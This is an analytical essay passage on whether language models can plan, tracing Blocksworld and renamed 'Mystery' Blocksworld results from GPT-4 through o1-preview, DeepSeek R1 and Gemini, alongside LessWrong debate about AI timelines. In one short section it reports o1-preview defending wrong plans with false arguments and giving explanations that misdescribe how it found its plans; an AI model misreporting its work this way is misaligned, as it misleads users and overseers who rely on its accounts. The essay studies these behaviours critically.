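The argument's weak point is that it compares retrieval with perfect planning. A perfect planner would solve every problem under any names, but GPT-4 solved only 35% of the ordinary problems, so it was already clear that it wasn't one. The more serious alternative to retrieval is an unreliable planner, which works from the rules but makes frequent mistakes, and makes more of them when the words are strange. To infer retrieval from the gap between ordinary and renamed problems, one has to show that such a planner would have solved far more than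 1 in 600 of the renamed ones. Kambhampati doesn't try to estimate this in his essay.

### The argument about timelines

When these results came out, Kambhampati joked in a footnote that people could stop a rogue GPT-4 by giving it a simple planning problem. Others took the possible consequences for AI risk more seriously. In June 2024 a pseudonymous writer, eggsyntax, published *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. The post is about timelines, or forecasts of when AI will be able to do the work people do.

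Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just argued that continued scaling could plausibly produce systems able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. François Chollet, who designed the ARC visual puzzles, held that language models would never reach that point, because they match new problems to old ones and cannot handle real novelty. In eggsyntax's view, the disagreement depended on whether language models can do general reasoning, which eggsyntax defines as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in unfamiliar situations. If they can, Aschenbrenner's forecast becomes much more plausible. If they can't, and neither scale nor added tools can fix that, dangerous AI is at least one major breakthrough away and nobody can forecast it by extending current trends.

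The post lists Blocksworld, scheduling tasks and ARC as evidence against generality. In it, eggsyntax calls the failure on renamed Blocksworld the strongest evidence that scaling would not help, since renaming removes the advantage a larger model gets from having seen more examples. But eggsyntax also cites a theoretical result that the transformer architecture these models use can in principle carry out general reasoning when it writes out intermediate steps. A low score from ten transformers therefore shows only that their training hadn't produced the ability, not that the architecture is incapable of it. eggsyntax leaves the question open, giving a 75% chance that models would keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they grew, and a 65% chance that the current approach, with tools, would eventually do original AI research.

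In the comments, several people accepted the evidence but doubted the conclusion about timelines. Seth Herd thought that the models' weaknesses should lengthen timelines somewhat, but not enough to justify ignoring very short ones, because developers could probably build systems around a model to compensate. Jan Kulveit argued that the weaknesses mainly add uncertainty, because if language models lack some crucial ingredient, a small system that has it might overtake them, and powerful AI could arrive sooner than expected from the trend lines. Nathan Helm-Burger expected existing models to help find a better architecture, but eggsyntax replied that a model that struggles to plan may also struggle with that search.

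Kulveit's point that a missing ingredient delays AI only if it is hard to find seems right to me, independent of Blocksworld. We can't infer anything about how hard it is to find from a score on renamed problems.

Other replies addressed the evidence itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out how much harder the renamed problems would be for people. A commenter called Violet Hour had some sympathy for the idea of approximate retrieval but thought Blocksworld gave only "limited evidence" for it, because many of Kambhampati's examples were needlessly hard to parse. A similar worry appears in a footnote to the post, which also mentions an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that failures on long tasks are simply a matter of reliability.

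### Small errors over many steps

Douglas and Bricken give the example of a model that fails at 5% of steps. If the steps are independent, it completes a 15-step task with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. In general, a model that gets each step right with probability p produces a valid n-step plan with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
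| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its chance of getting all eight steps of a plan right falls from 43% to 6%. The validator would then reject nearly all of the model's plans, even though the model still got most steps right. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has no ability to follow the rules.

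The same formula can be used to estimate accuracy per step from the overall score. If we assume for simplicity that every test problem takes eight steps, GPT-4's zero-shot score of 35% on ordinary problems corresponds to an accuracy of 88% per step, and its score of 1 in 600 on renamed problems corresponds to 45%. With an example in the prompt, the figures are 87% and 68%. The effect of renaming looks less severe on this scale, but in the zero-shot case it still raises the error rate per step more than fourfold, from 12% to 55%.

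The models' per-step accuracy on renamed problems was probably below even 0.45. The test set includes problems with solutions as short as two steps, and a model with that accuracy would solve about a fifth of those. Valmeekam and colleagues observed that the models struggled even with the smallest renamed problems, which have few steps over which errors can accumulate. Compounding can make a moderate loss of accuracy look like a huge one, but it is unlikely to fully explain a score of zero.

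Real errors aren't independent either. A model that misreads one rule will get it wrong every time, so it can fail a whole test set while handling the other rules well. The formula also gives the same decline with length for a model that retrieves each step from memory as for one that reasons badly, if their accuracy per step is the same.

### Words that get in the way

The wording of the Mystery prompt could easily cause systematic misreadings. eggsyntax complains in a footnote that the names conflict with normal English usage: "pain object" is supposed to be a fact, and one object can "feast" another. The prepositions can mislead too. "Overcome c from a" means to stack c on a, although "from" usually suggests taking something away. A model might be able to reason about the rules and still fail because its knowledge of English repeatedly leads it to misread them.

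An experiment on a different task shows how strong such interference can be. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) gave ChatGPT logical rules and facts about people, with random strings of four to eight letters as the names of the relations. Given statements such as "ckxovsaq(Alina, Philipp)", ChatGPT made up social meanings for the strings, such as being a friend, being outgoing and trusting someone, and reasoned from those. Short labels such as "r1" gave better results than random letters, although the logic was the same. The paper attributes this to the way models split an unfamiliar string into fragments.

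This makes it risky to conclude from a low score that a model isn't reasoning, but it is only a partial defense of the models. Reasoning that fails when a relation has an odd name is still much less general than the reasoning in a logic textbook. GPT-4's even lower one-shot score with random names in 2023 also counts against the interference account. Neither eggsyntax nor the Arizona State group's critics in the comments had the obvious control, a renamed version in natural English. eggsyntax thought it plausible that models would do much better on one, but also that they wouldn't.

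### How people cope with renaming

Greenblatt's objection concerned human performance, but nobody had tested people on Mystery Blocksworld. Without human scores, researchers could not tell how much changing the names should lower a competent but imperfect reasoner's score.

The closest substitute is *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Students solve these by working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. The researchers disguised each language by consistently swapping its letters. An expert wrote separate rules for each problem to preserve the patterns needed to solve it. In Turkish, for instance, the vowel in a suffix depends on the vowel before it, so certain vowels had to stay in pairs.

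They then ran a randomised trial with 172 people who had no special training. Each person got one of six relatively easy puzzles, in either its original or its disguised spelling, and had up to 45 minutes to solve it. The puzzles appeared as images to make it harder to look up the answers. People who scored well received a bonus.

| | Original spelling | Disguised spelling | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
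| People | 21.7% | 16.0% | 74% |
| Language models | 27.8% | 15.0% | 54% |

People did worse when the spelling changed, even though two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the disguised puzzles. The evidence for the human drop is modest, with p-values of 0.041 in one analysis and 0.059 in another, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The puzzles were also very hard for the participants, and random guessing would have scored about 9%. If we subtract that from every score, people kept about 54% of their advantage over guessing when the spelling changed, and the models kept about 31%.

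The model result in this comparison is an average over strong and weak models. Elsewhere in the paper, Khouja and colleagues report a smaller average drop for models on the same puzzles, from 45% to 37%, and a drop of 5.8 points for reasoning models, about the same as for people. They don't reconcile the two sets of averages, so the claim that models lose about twice as much as people is uncertain.

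It is not clear why people did worse. They spent somewhat less time on the disguised puzzles, which may mean that the strange-looking text discouraged them. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also starts from the observation that people find deliberately disguised computer code harder to understand. So a drop after renaming does not prove that a solver cannot reason.

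But people's scores dropped far less than GPT-4's. People kept about three quarters of their score on the puzzles, while GPT-4 kept about 0.5% of its zero-shot score on Blocksworld. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because most participants didn't know the puzzle languages, so changing the spelling took away little that was familiar to them. On Mystery Blocksworld, people would also lose the mental picture of the blocks, but it would be surprising if almost everyone failed.

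### Giving GPT-4 the translation

Valmeekam and colleagues tested more directly what GPT-4 was missing by putting the whole dictionary, which matched the changed names to the original ones, in the prompt. Language models are good at translating between formats, and GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems. If it could combine the two abilities, it should be able to translate a renamed problem into one about blocks, solve it, and translate the plan back.

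The prompt first gives the Mystery rules as usual. It then suggests thinking of the objects as alphabet blocks that one hand stacks on a table, and explains every Mystery term that way. "Harmony", for example, is a codeword for an empty hand. The prompt adds that working in block terms may help, but that the final plan must use the original terms.

GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems. The group calls this a very small improvement, although it is many times the 0.2% that GPT-4 scored without an example or a dictionary. It is more useful to compare the result with the 35% that GPT-4 would have scored if translation had not lowered its accuracy, and 10% is less than a third of that.

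This rules out the explanation of the original failure most favorable to GPT-4, that it could solve the problems but hadn't noticed they were about blocks. It also weakens the interference objection, because the prompt replaces the misleading meanings with the right ones. But it doesn't remove that objection, because GPT-4 still had to read the problem and write the plan in the misleading words.

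Translation errors also compound. One four-block Mystery problem that the group printed has thirteen things to translate: eight starting facts, one goal and the four actions in its shortest plan. If GPT-4 translated each correctly 90% of the time, it would get all thirteen right about 25% of the time. Multiplying that by its 35% success rate on ordinary problems gives about 9%, close to the observed 10%. But 90% is a poor rate for looking up terms in a dictionary on the same page, and the group's premise was that models translate well. Either GPT-4 translated much less reliably while solving a planning problem than when translation was its only task, or it often didn't translate at all.

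The published result doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. A standard model has to write down the translated problem to work from it, and the prompt only suggested that GPT-4 might do so. Asking for the translation, the plan and the translation back in three separate prompts would have shown which step failed. The experiment does show that GPT-4 had two abilities that together would have solved many renamed problems, but usually failed to combine them even when told how.

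## September 2024: o1 and the first large gain on renamed problems

In September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini. Valmeekam and colleagues ran both on PlanBench within a week of the release. With no worked example in the prompt, o1-preview solved 317 of the 600 Mystery problems, while the best standard model had solved 5.

### The scores

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random names | Retained, Mystery | Retained, random |
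|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 587 (97.8%) | 317 (52.8%) | 224 (37.3%) | 54% | 38% |
| o1-mini | 340 (56.6%) | 115 (19.1%) | 21 (3.5%) | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 213 (35.5%) | 0 (0%) | – | 0% | – |

All of these results are zero-shot. The o1-mini score on random names comes from *LLMs and Planning*, the group's code repository, which also hosts a leaderboard.

With Mystery names, o1-preview was a little over half as accurate as it was when the problems were about blocks, and GPT-4o solved none. Even with random strings for names, o1-preview solved 224 problems, slightly more than the 213 that GPT-4o solved when the problems were about blocks.

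*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, also covers DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from China. The accompanying leaderboard lists the same percentages for o1-preview as the first report.

In a longer round of tests in October 2024, the group also changed the names in Logistics, the package-delivery domain. o1-preview's score fell from 94% to 52%, so it kept 55% of its original score, almost exactly the same share as in Blocksworld. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the loss had little to do with the choice of words like "attack" and "province".

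A worked example had raised the Mystery score of every standard model that could solve any of the problems, but it lowered o1-preview's score from 317 to 247. If the standard models gained by copying from the example, o1-preview was probably doing something else. But the longer prompt may simply have hurt its performance, since OpenAI had advised users to keep o1 prompts simple and direct.

After renaming, o1-preview kept a far larger share of its accuracy than GPT-4 did, but its error rate per step rose by a larger factor. If every plan is again assumed to take eight steps, renaming raised GPT-4's error rate per step from 12% to 55%, a bit under fivefold, and o1-preview's from about 0.3% to 7.7%, nearly thirtyfold. o1-preview was still much better than GPT-4 on both versions, but it made many more mistakes after renaming, whereas a solver that worked only from the rules would make no more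 than before.

Unlike in earlier rounds, the group had GPT-4o-mini translate the answers into PDDL before checking them, because o1-preview didn't always keep to the requested format. The group also ran o1-preview at its default temperature of 1 instead of 0, so a second run would give somewhat different totals. Neither change could plausibly explain the jump from 0 to 317.

### What o1-preview wrote

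OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but the visible answers give some idea of what the model was tracking. In the Mystery sample that Valmeekam and colleagues print, b craves c at the start, and the goal is for c to crave b. o1-preview gave a four-action plan and listed each action's preconditions and effects, noting where every fact came from. For instance, it noted that "province object c" held at step 3 because step 1 had added it. In 2023, GPT-4 had treated "planet object d" as true when its own record of the state showed otherwise.

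That sample alone is weak evidence of planning. The group's published Mystery prompts had used the same problem and solution as their worked example since 2023, so the answer could have appeared word for word in o1-preview's training data.

o1-preview also solved the group's sample with random names, which is the same problem written in strings that nobody had published. Its commentary, however, misdescribed the first action, which is unstacking under another name. o1-preview said that the action "reverses the relationship" between the two objects, but unstacking removes the relationship, and the plan needs three more steps to establish the reverse. The model gave a wrong explanation with a correct plan, so its explanations are a poor guide to how it found its plans.

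### New names in a new prompt

The Mystery names had been public for a year and a half when o1-preview came out, so contamination could have explained its score. To check, the group created Randomized Mystery Blocksworld, which used random strings generated just before testing. A model that had only memorized answers under the Mystery names would have dropped to about zero. o1-preview still solved 224 problems, so memorized answers can explain at most part of the 317 it solved under the Mystery names.

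Testing o1 on freshly generated strings doesn't rule out that it had been trained on other planning problems, perhaps even disguised ones. Developers train reasoning models on questions whose answers a program can check, and planning problems suit this well because a generator can produce any number of them and a validator can grade every answer. OpenAI did not publish what o1 was trained on.

The drop from 317 to 224 is harder to interpret. It is more than five standard errors, so it isn't noise. It could come from contamination of the Mystery set, from the difficulty of handling sixteen-character strings, or from the prompt, which the group changed at the same time as the names.

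It is not entirely clear how much the prompt changed. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the new prompts as full PDDL specifications, but the sample they print for a solvable problem is in prose, and the leaderboard also labels the set as natural language. Only the sample for an unsolvable problem is in PDDL.

If the prompts were in PDDL, the format itself could have lowered the score considerably. In the 2023 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4's score on ordinary problems halved when the prompts changed from prose to PDDL. Nobody ran o1-preview on the 600 ordinary problems in PDDL, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the random names. If PDDL had also halved o1-preview's score on ordinary problems, to about 49%, then 37.3% under random names would mean that it retained about 76% of that score. If the format made no difference, it retained 38%. The true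 figure could lie anywhere between, though a halving seems unlikely because o1-preview was so strong on ordinary problems.

If the prompts were in prose, they had a different flaw that could cause errors, because they used the same names in two ways. The rules use "object_0" and "object_1" as placeholders for whatever an action applies to, while the problem uses "object_0" to "object_3" as the names of particular objects. In the printed sample, the last action puts object_2 on object_1, so the solver has to read "object_0" in the rule as object_2. The Mystery prompt avoids this clash by writing "object" and "other object" in the rules and "object a" in the problem.

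Either way, the comparison between 52.8% and 37.3% can't show how much random names lower accuracy compared with misleading ones. The 37.3% is most useful as a lower bound, showing that o1-preview could solve over a third of the problems with names it had never seen, in a prompt that may have been harder to read.

### Plans of twenty steps or more

The standard 600 problems have at most five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. It solved 26 of them, or 23.6%, and most of those needed fewer than 28 steps.

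The fall is too steep for compounding errors to explain. If o1-preview had kept to the error rate of 0.3% per step implied by the short problems, it would still have solved 90% to 95% of problems in this range. Its score of 23.6% on plans of about 28 steps implies an error rate of about 5% per step. Each step was much harder to get right, presumably because the model had more blocks to keep track of.

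Two other things may have lowered the score. The long problems were in PDDL and the short ones in prose, so here too the format changed along with the length. The group also noticed that the number of reasoning tokens stopped rising once problems got difficult, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the preview version. Such a cap would hurt performance most on the problems that need the most reasoning.

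The group prints one of o1-preview's answers. It is wrong, but close. From bottom to top, the blocks start in a single tower in the order a, c, e, f, b, d, and the goal is the order e, f, a, c, b, d. The plan begins:

1. unstack d from b
2. put down d
3. unstack b from f
4. stack b on c

Step 4 is illegal because c is still in the middle of the tower with e on top of it. The goal includes b on c, but o1-preview tried to put it there too early. It then put d on b and went on to dismantle and rebuild the rest of the tower without a mistake. If it had put b on the table at step 4 and left out the next two actions, the remaining 20 steps would have been a valid plan of the shortest possible length.

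o1-preview failed three out of four larger problems in this test, even with the names unchanged. This matters when interpreting the tests with changed names, because its 97.8% on ordinary problems could otherwise suggest that names were its only weakness.

### Problems with no solution

OpenAI claimed when it launched o1 that the model could now recognise when a problem has no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by adding one fact to the goal of each of 100 short problems, so that no plan could reach it. One goal, for example, required d to be on c and c to be on d. They wrote these prompts in PDDL so that a loose reading of "on" couldn't explain a wrong answer.

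| Response to an unsolvable problem | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| States that no plan exists | 27% | 16% |
| Gives an empty plan without explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Gives a full plan | 54% | 79% |

The group counts an empty plan as wrong because it is correct only when the goal is already true. A more generous grader might take it as a sign that the model had noticed something was wrong, which would raise the figure for ordinary Blocksworld to 46%. Even then, o1-preview gave an impossible plan more than half the time.

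The new ability also led o1-preview to call some solvable problems impossible. In these tests, it made this mistake on 11.5% of solvable problems with random names, or about 69 of 600, but never on those with ordinary names. That error rate is almost as high as the 16% rate at which it correctly identified impossible problems with random names. Given equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems with random names, it would be right only about 58% of the time when it declared one impossible.

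The fall from 27% to 16% is based on 100 problems and is about two standard errors, so the evidence that renaming hurt this ability is only moderate. The rise in false alarms from 0% to 11.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

o1-preview sometimes defended its wrong answers, which Valmeekam and colleagues jokingly described as a move from hallucinating to gaslighting. In one case it argued that a goal fact should count as met because it had been true at some point during the plan, although it was false at the end. In another it claimed that block a was on block c because a was on b and b was on c. A person might accept the second claim as ordinary English, but the PDDL rules don't allow it, and the prompt had told the model to make no further assumptions.

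### Time and money

Renaming made o1-preview slower as well as less accurate. It took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary problems, 83 seconds under Mystery names and 111 seconds under random names. o1-mini went from 11 seconds to 36 under Mystery names. Only the names differ between these versions, so the extra time is another sign that names affect the model's performance, and it may show up even on problems the model eventually solves. Server load at OpenAI also affects these averages, but it is unlikely to explain a doubling.

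Fast Downward solved every problem, taking an average of 0.12 seconds in the October round. It was between two and three orders of magnitude faster than o1 according to figures from Valmeekam and colleagues, although they describe it as "many orders of magnitude" faster.

o1-preview was also much more expensive, at $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $3.69 for o1-mini and $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost. Most of o1-preview's cost came from reasoning tokens, which OpenAI charged at the higher output rate and users couldn't limit. The group spent $1,897.55 on the two o1 models in less than a week.

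The cost is a good reason not to use o1-preview for Blocksworld, but it has no bearing on whether the model reasoned its way to an answer. The cost argument also soon weakened. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, April 2025) listed DeepSeek R1 at $2.07 per 100 problems, about a twentieth of o1-preview's price, with similar accuracy on ordinary problems and somewhat lower accuracy on Mystery ones.

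### Adding a validator

To deal with wrong plans, the group preferred LLM-Modulo, their name for the feedback loop with a validator that they had tried on GPT-4. The loop releases a plan only when the validator accepts it, so every plan it releases is correct, but it isn't guaranteed to release one.

The loop had helped GPT-4 a lot on ordinary Blocksworld and very little on Mystery Blocksworld. In the October tests, Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1 improved too. On the 110 long problems, o1-mini went from 0.9% to 10%. (The leaderboard gives 10% as o1-mini's score on this set without mentioning the loop, which makes the model look ten times better than it was alone.)

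A loop can help simply by giving the model more chances. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts were independent, ten attempts at o1-preview's 23.6% success rate on the long problems would include at least one success 93% of the time. At o1-mini's 0.9% rate, it would take about twelve attempts to have a 10% chance of at least one success, so o1-mini's gain could be little more than the effect of repeated tries. In practice, a model that misunderstands a problem tends to keep misunderstanding it, so repetition alone would produce smaller gains than these calculations suggest.

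The feedback should also help, especially when a plan is nearly correct. For the tower plan above, the validator would report that step 4 requires c to be clear. o1-preview got every other part of that problem right, so this message might well have been enough to fix the plan.

A validator also rejects any impossible plan that the model presents as a solution. But it can't recognise an unsolvable problem either. It would reject one plan after another until the rounds ran out, and the user would not know whether the problem had no solution or the model had failed to find one. A classical planner can determine this for small problems by searching every reachable state.

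The journal version presents these results as a point against OpenAI's advice to use o1 alone with simple prompts. This criticism seems fair as practical guidance. But the loop's score measures the model and validator together, which limits what it shows about the model's ability to generalise. The validator detects the model's illegal moves, which was the hardest part for o1-preview to do itself.

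### Extra training or extra computation

OpenAI changed at least two things between GPT-4o and o1. It trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and it let o1 use far more computation on each answer. It may also have changed the underlying model. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1's underlying model was a modified GPT-4o, but OpenAI did not confirm this.

To separate the effect of the reasoning training from the effect of using more reasoning tokens, researchers would have to test the same base model with and without the training, and the same trained model with a small and a large token allowance. Nobody outside OpenAI could run either test in 2024, but there are some partial comparisons.

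Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, was almost as good as o1-mini at ordinary Blocksworld, solving 329 problems to o1-mini's 340. With Mystery names, Claude solved none and o1-mini solved 115. So something about the way the reasoning models worked helped with unfamiliar names in particular, beyond any general advantage at Blocksworld.

Extra computation without the training seems to have helped much less. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 9% of the Mystery problems with the step-by-step prompt, under which it wrote out every state. Another way to use extra computation is to ask a standard model many times and have a validator pick out any valid plan. One answer from o1-preview cost as much as about 65 from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score of 0 out of 600 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5% per attempt. Even at that rate, 65 independent attempts would solve only about 28% of the Mystery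 problems, well below o1-preview's 52.8%.

In the journal version, Valmeekam and colleagues report a case study in which other methods did as well as o1 at the same cost. This is easy to believe for ordinary Blocksworld, since GPT-4o solved more than a third of those problems on its first attempt, and ten independent attempts would nearly always include a valid plan. The arithmetic above makes it much harder to believe for Mystery Blocksworld, at least if the method is simply running GPT-4o repeatedly.

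But reasoning training alone didn't make a model robust to renaming. o1-mini had this training and took more than three times as long on Mystery problems as on ordinary ones, yet it retained only 34% of its accuracy under Mystery names and 6% under random ones. o1-preview retained 54% and 38%. One plausible reason is that o1-mini is smaller and makes more mistakes when it has to keep track of arbitrary names through long reasoning. If so, reasoning training gives a model a method for solving renamed problems, and how often the method works depends on how reliably the model carries out each step. The scores fit this explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

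### eggsyntax changes position

In June 2024, eggsyntax called the failure on renamed Blocksworld the strongest evidence that scaling would not produce general reasoning. About four months later, eggsyntax published a second post, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), which treats the rise to 52.8% as the most important new result. It concludes that people should consider language models more likely to scale directly to human-level AI, and should expect that sooner.

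The post raises the earlier forecasts. The probability that models would keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC went from 75% to 100%, because this had now happened. The probability that the current approach, with tools, would eventually do original AI research went from 65% to 80%. eggsyntax still thought it unlikely that language models alone would reach the ARC grand prize mark before hybrid systems, but raised the probability from 10% to 20%.

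eggsyntax's other evidence had weakened too, but less decisively. A commenter had found that a paper on scheduling tasks was full of errors. On ARC, o1-preview scored 21.2% and GPT-4o 9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached 21%, so a standard model had made the same gain without o1's training. Mystery Blocksworld was the test on which the new kind of model clearly separated from the old, and that is why so much of the argument rests on it.

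According to a footnote, the comparison is not quite equal because o1-preview used much more computation per answer. eggsyntax doesn't think this matters, because the question was whether language models can do general reasoning at all, and companies will happily pay for extra computation if it gets them better research. This is a good answer to the objection about cost. But because of the extra computation, the result doesn't show whether a larger standard model could have matched o1-preview through scale alone, which was part of the question in the June post.

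Commenters mostly accepted the result but disagreed about what it implied. One suggested that it doesn't matter whether models learn to reason through scale, training or added tools, as long as some combination works. Another thought o1 was about as smart as its underlying model and only better at turning that intelligence into long chains of reasoning. A third was impressed by the Mystery score but doubted that success on toy problems implied a path to human-level AI, because people prepare the whole setting in which a language model works, including the language it reasons in.

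After a commenter challenged the post by citing a benchmark that o1-preview did badly on, eggsyntax made the more modest claim that o1-preview "knocks down the best evidence that I knew of" against general reasoning on novel problems. This is much easier to defend than the post's title, because the 2024 argument for retrieval relied on a near-total failure, and o1-preview did not fail that badly. It still leaves open how general the reasoning is, and a model that loses almost half of its accuracy when the names change has an obvious limitation.

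### Had the critics moved the goalposts?

Valmeekam and colleagues were less enthusiastic about the same results. They called o1-preview's performance a "quantum improvement" on the benchmark, but concluded that the gains were "not general or robust", citing its results on long plans and unsolvable problems. In a footnote, eggsyntax wrote of "restraining myself with some difficulty from jumping up and down and yelling" about how far the researchers had moved the goalposts.

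The charge has some merit. In 2023 the group's main evidence that language models match patterns and do not reason was that their performance collapsed when problems were renamed. When a model then solved half the renamed problems, the group's report devoted much of its space to cost, speed and guarantees of correctness, none of which had been part of the argument about reasoning. People can reason even though they plan slowly, are expensive to hire and make mistakes.

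The group hadn't changed its standard for robustness. It had always expected reasoning to work whatever the names were, and o1-preview lost almost half of its accuracy when they changed. By calling o1 an approximate reasoner, the group accepted that its old description of language models didn't fit o1, which was a real concession after two years of arguing that such models can't plan. Longer plans were a natural next test once a model could solve nearly all the short ones, and the group had designed PlanBench from the start as a set of tools for making new tests.

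*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), an independent pilot study covering a range of planning tasks, also found that o1 improved on GPT-4. It followed constraints better, which the study attributed to o1 checking its own work. The model generalised fairly well in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms, but did much worse in Termes, a construction task that requires more spatial reasoning and whose actions are less directly linked to their description in words.

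The fullest reply to eggsyntax is the 2025 essay by Kambhampati and colleagues, although it doesn't mention the post. They say that o1 and R1 were the first models to make "non-trivial progress" on Mystery Blocksworld, and they find this more impressive than the near-perfect scores on ordinary problems. They add that solving some of the simplest renamed problems is still far from the reliability that practical uses require. They think reasoning models are best seen as generators that guess right more often, and that anyone who needs a correct plan should still check it with a validator.

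Up to this point the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, because each side was right about a different question. eggsyntax asked whether language models could reason about unfamiliar problems at all, and the rise from zero to half is strong evidence that they can. But the model still failed 47% of five-block puzzles, which is strong evidence that it couldn't be trusted, the question Kambhampati and colleagues were asking.

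They differ more deeply over what the training does. Kambhampati and colleagues describe it as gradually "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their view, a separate program does the real reasoning during training by checking the model's attempts. The model then learns to produce directly what it could previously reach only by luck and with outside help. They write that it is still unsettled whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

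This description is too broad because it fits almost any result. In 2024, Kambhampati's retrieval account made the testable prediction that a model that retrieves should do badly once the names change. o1-preview solved 224 problems whose names were random strings generated after its training. If it did so by retrieval, it must have retrieved something like a procedure for applying rules to arbitrary symbols, and it is hard to say how this differs from a limited ability to reason.

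In their account of the training, they also point out that reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes finds a correct answer, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. GPT-4o had solved none of the 600 Mystery problems. If o1 was built from a similar model, it would have learned very little from practice on Mystery problems alone, at least at first. It probably learned most of what it used here from other problems, whether easier planning tasks or mathematics and code.

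## 2025 and 2026: later reasoning models on the original problems

In September 2024, o1-preview solved 52.8% of PlanBench's Mystery problems. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had scored 97% on a sample of them. Scores reported between those dates are hard to compare because researchers used different samples, prompts and methods of checking answers. In one study, two of the newest models scored more than 60 percentage points apart.

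### Three scores for DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 has scores of about 43%, 80% and 0% on problems called "Mystery".

The 43% figure comes from the Arizona State group's *PlanBench Static Test Set Leaderboard*. With prose prompts and no worked example, R1 solved 99.1% of the 600 ordinary problems and 43.3% of the 600 Mystery problems. It was slightly better than o1-preview on the ordinary problems but almost ten percentage points worse on the Mystery ones. R1 kept 44% of its ordinary accuracy under the changed names, compared with 54% for o1-preview.

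Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, give the same two percentages for R1. Their scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also match the Arizona State figures to the decimal, so they probably reused the published results. If so, their paper doesn't independently confirm the 43.3%. In another experiment, apparently a new run, R1 scored 94.0% and GPT-4o scored 55.0% on ordinary problems written in prose. Valmeekam and colleagues had measured 35.5% for GPT-4o, so a different prompt and settings can apparently change a score by about 20 points.

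The paper is mainly about a feedback loop like the Arizona State group's, with an added program that infers which goal the plan seems to be heading for. The model gets up to five chances to revise its plan. With this help, R1's score on the Mystery problems rose from 43.3% to 65.5%, correcting about 39% of its failures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from zero to about 4%.

R1's gain is large, but smaller than repeated attempts alone would produce if its errors were random. Six independent attempts, each with a 43.3% chance of success, would include at least one valid plan 97% of the time. R1 must have kept failing on many of the same problems, even with the validator's feedback on its errors.

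The 80% figure is for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of the model. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested it on 100 Mystery problems. Over three runs at the default temperature of 1, it averaged 79.7%. A random sample of 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points, so the choice of sample can't explain a rise of 36 points. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek had improved the model, although a different prompt may have contributed.

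The zero comes from a different test. *Inspire or Predict?* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 problems, each with 21 to 42 objects, from McDermott's original Mystery domain, the disguised delivery problem of 1998. R1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 solved none of them. Fast Downward solved 15, with a limit of three minutes per problem.

Yu and colleagues attribute the models' failure to the random words, but they didn't test the same problems with ordinary names. GPT-5 also solved only 9 of their 42 Logistics problems, which use ordinary names. The size of the problems could therefore account for much of the failure, and the result doesn't contradict R1's 43.3% on puzzles with five blocks or fewer.

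### Around 80% by the end of 2025

Ishay and Lee tested five models in November and December 2025. They also tried a method in which the model translates the problem into answer set programming, a language of logical rules, instead of writing the plan itself. A solver called Clingo then searches for a solution. The model receives the solver's output and can revise its program up to ten times. The prompt includes a short guide to the programming language.

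| Model | Mystery problems solved alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3% | 13.7% |

Ishay and Lee give no scores for ordinary Blocksworld, so nobody can calculate how much of their accuracy these models kept when the names changed. If Gemini 2.5 Pro would have solved nearly all the ordinary problems, as o1-preview and the first R1 did, it kept about 84% of its accuracy.

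In the solver column, the solver does the search, and the model only has to state the renamed rules correctly in a program. The two Gemini models did this for nearly every problem, so when they failed on their own, they had probably understood the rules and made mistakes while searching for a plan or tracking the state. This is some evidence against the idea that odd words make a model misread the rules, because a misread rule would usually end up in the program too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the solver's output gave the models a chance to notice their mistakes. Their first drafts were right for 86% and 70% of the problems.

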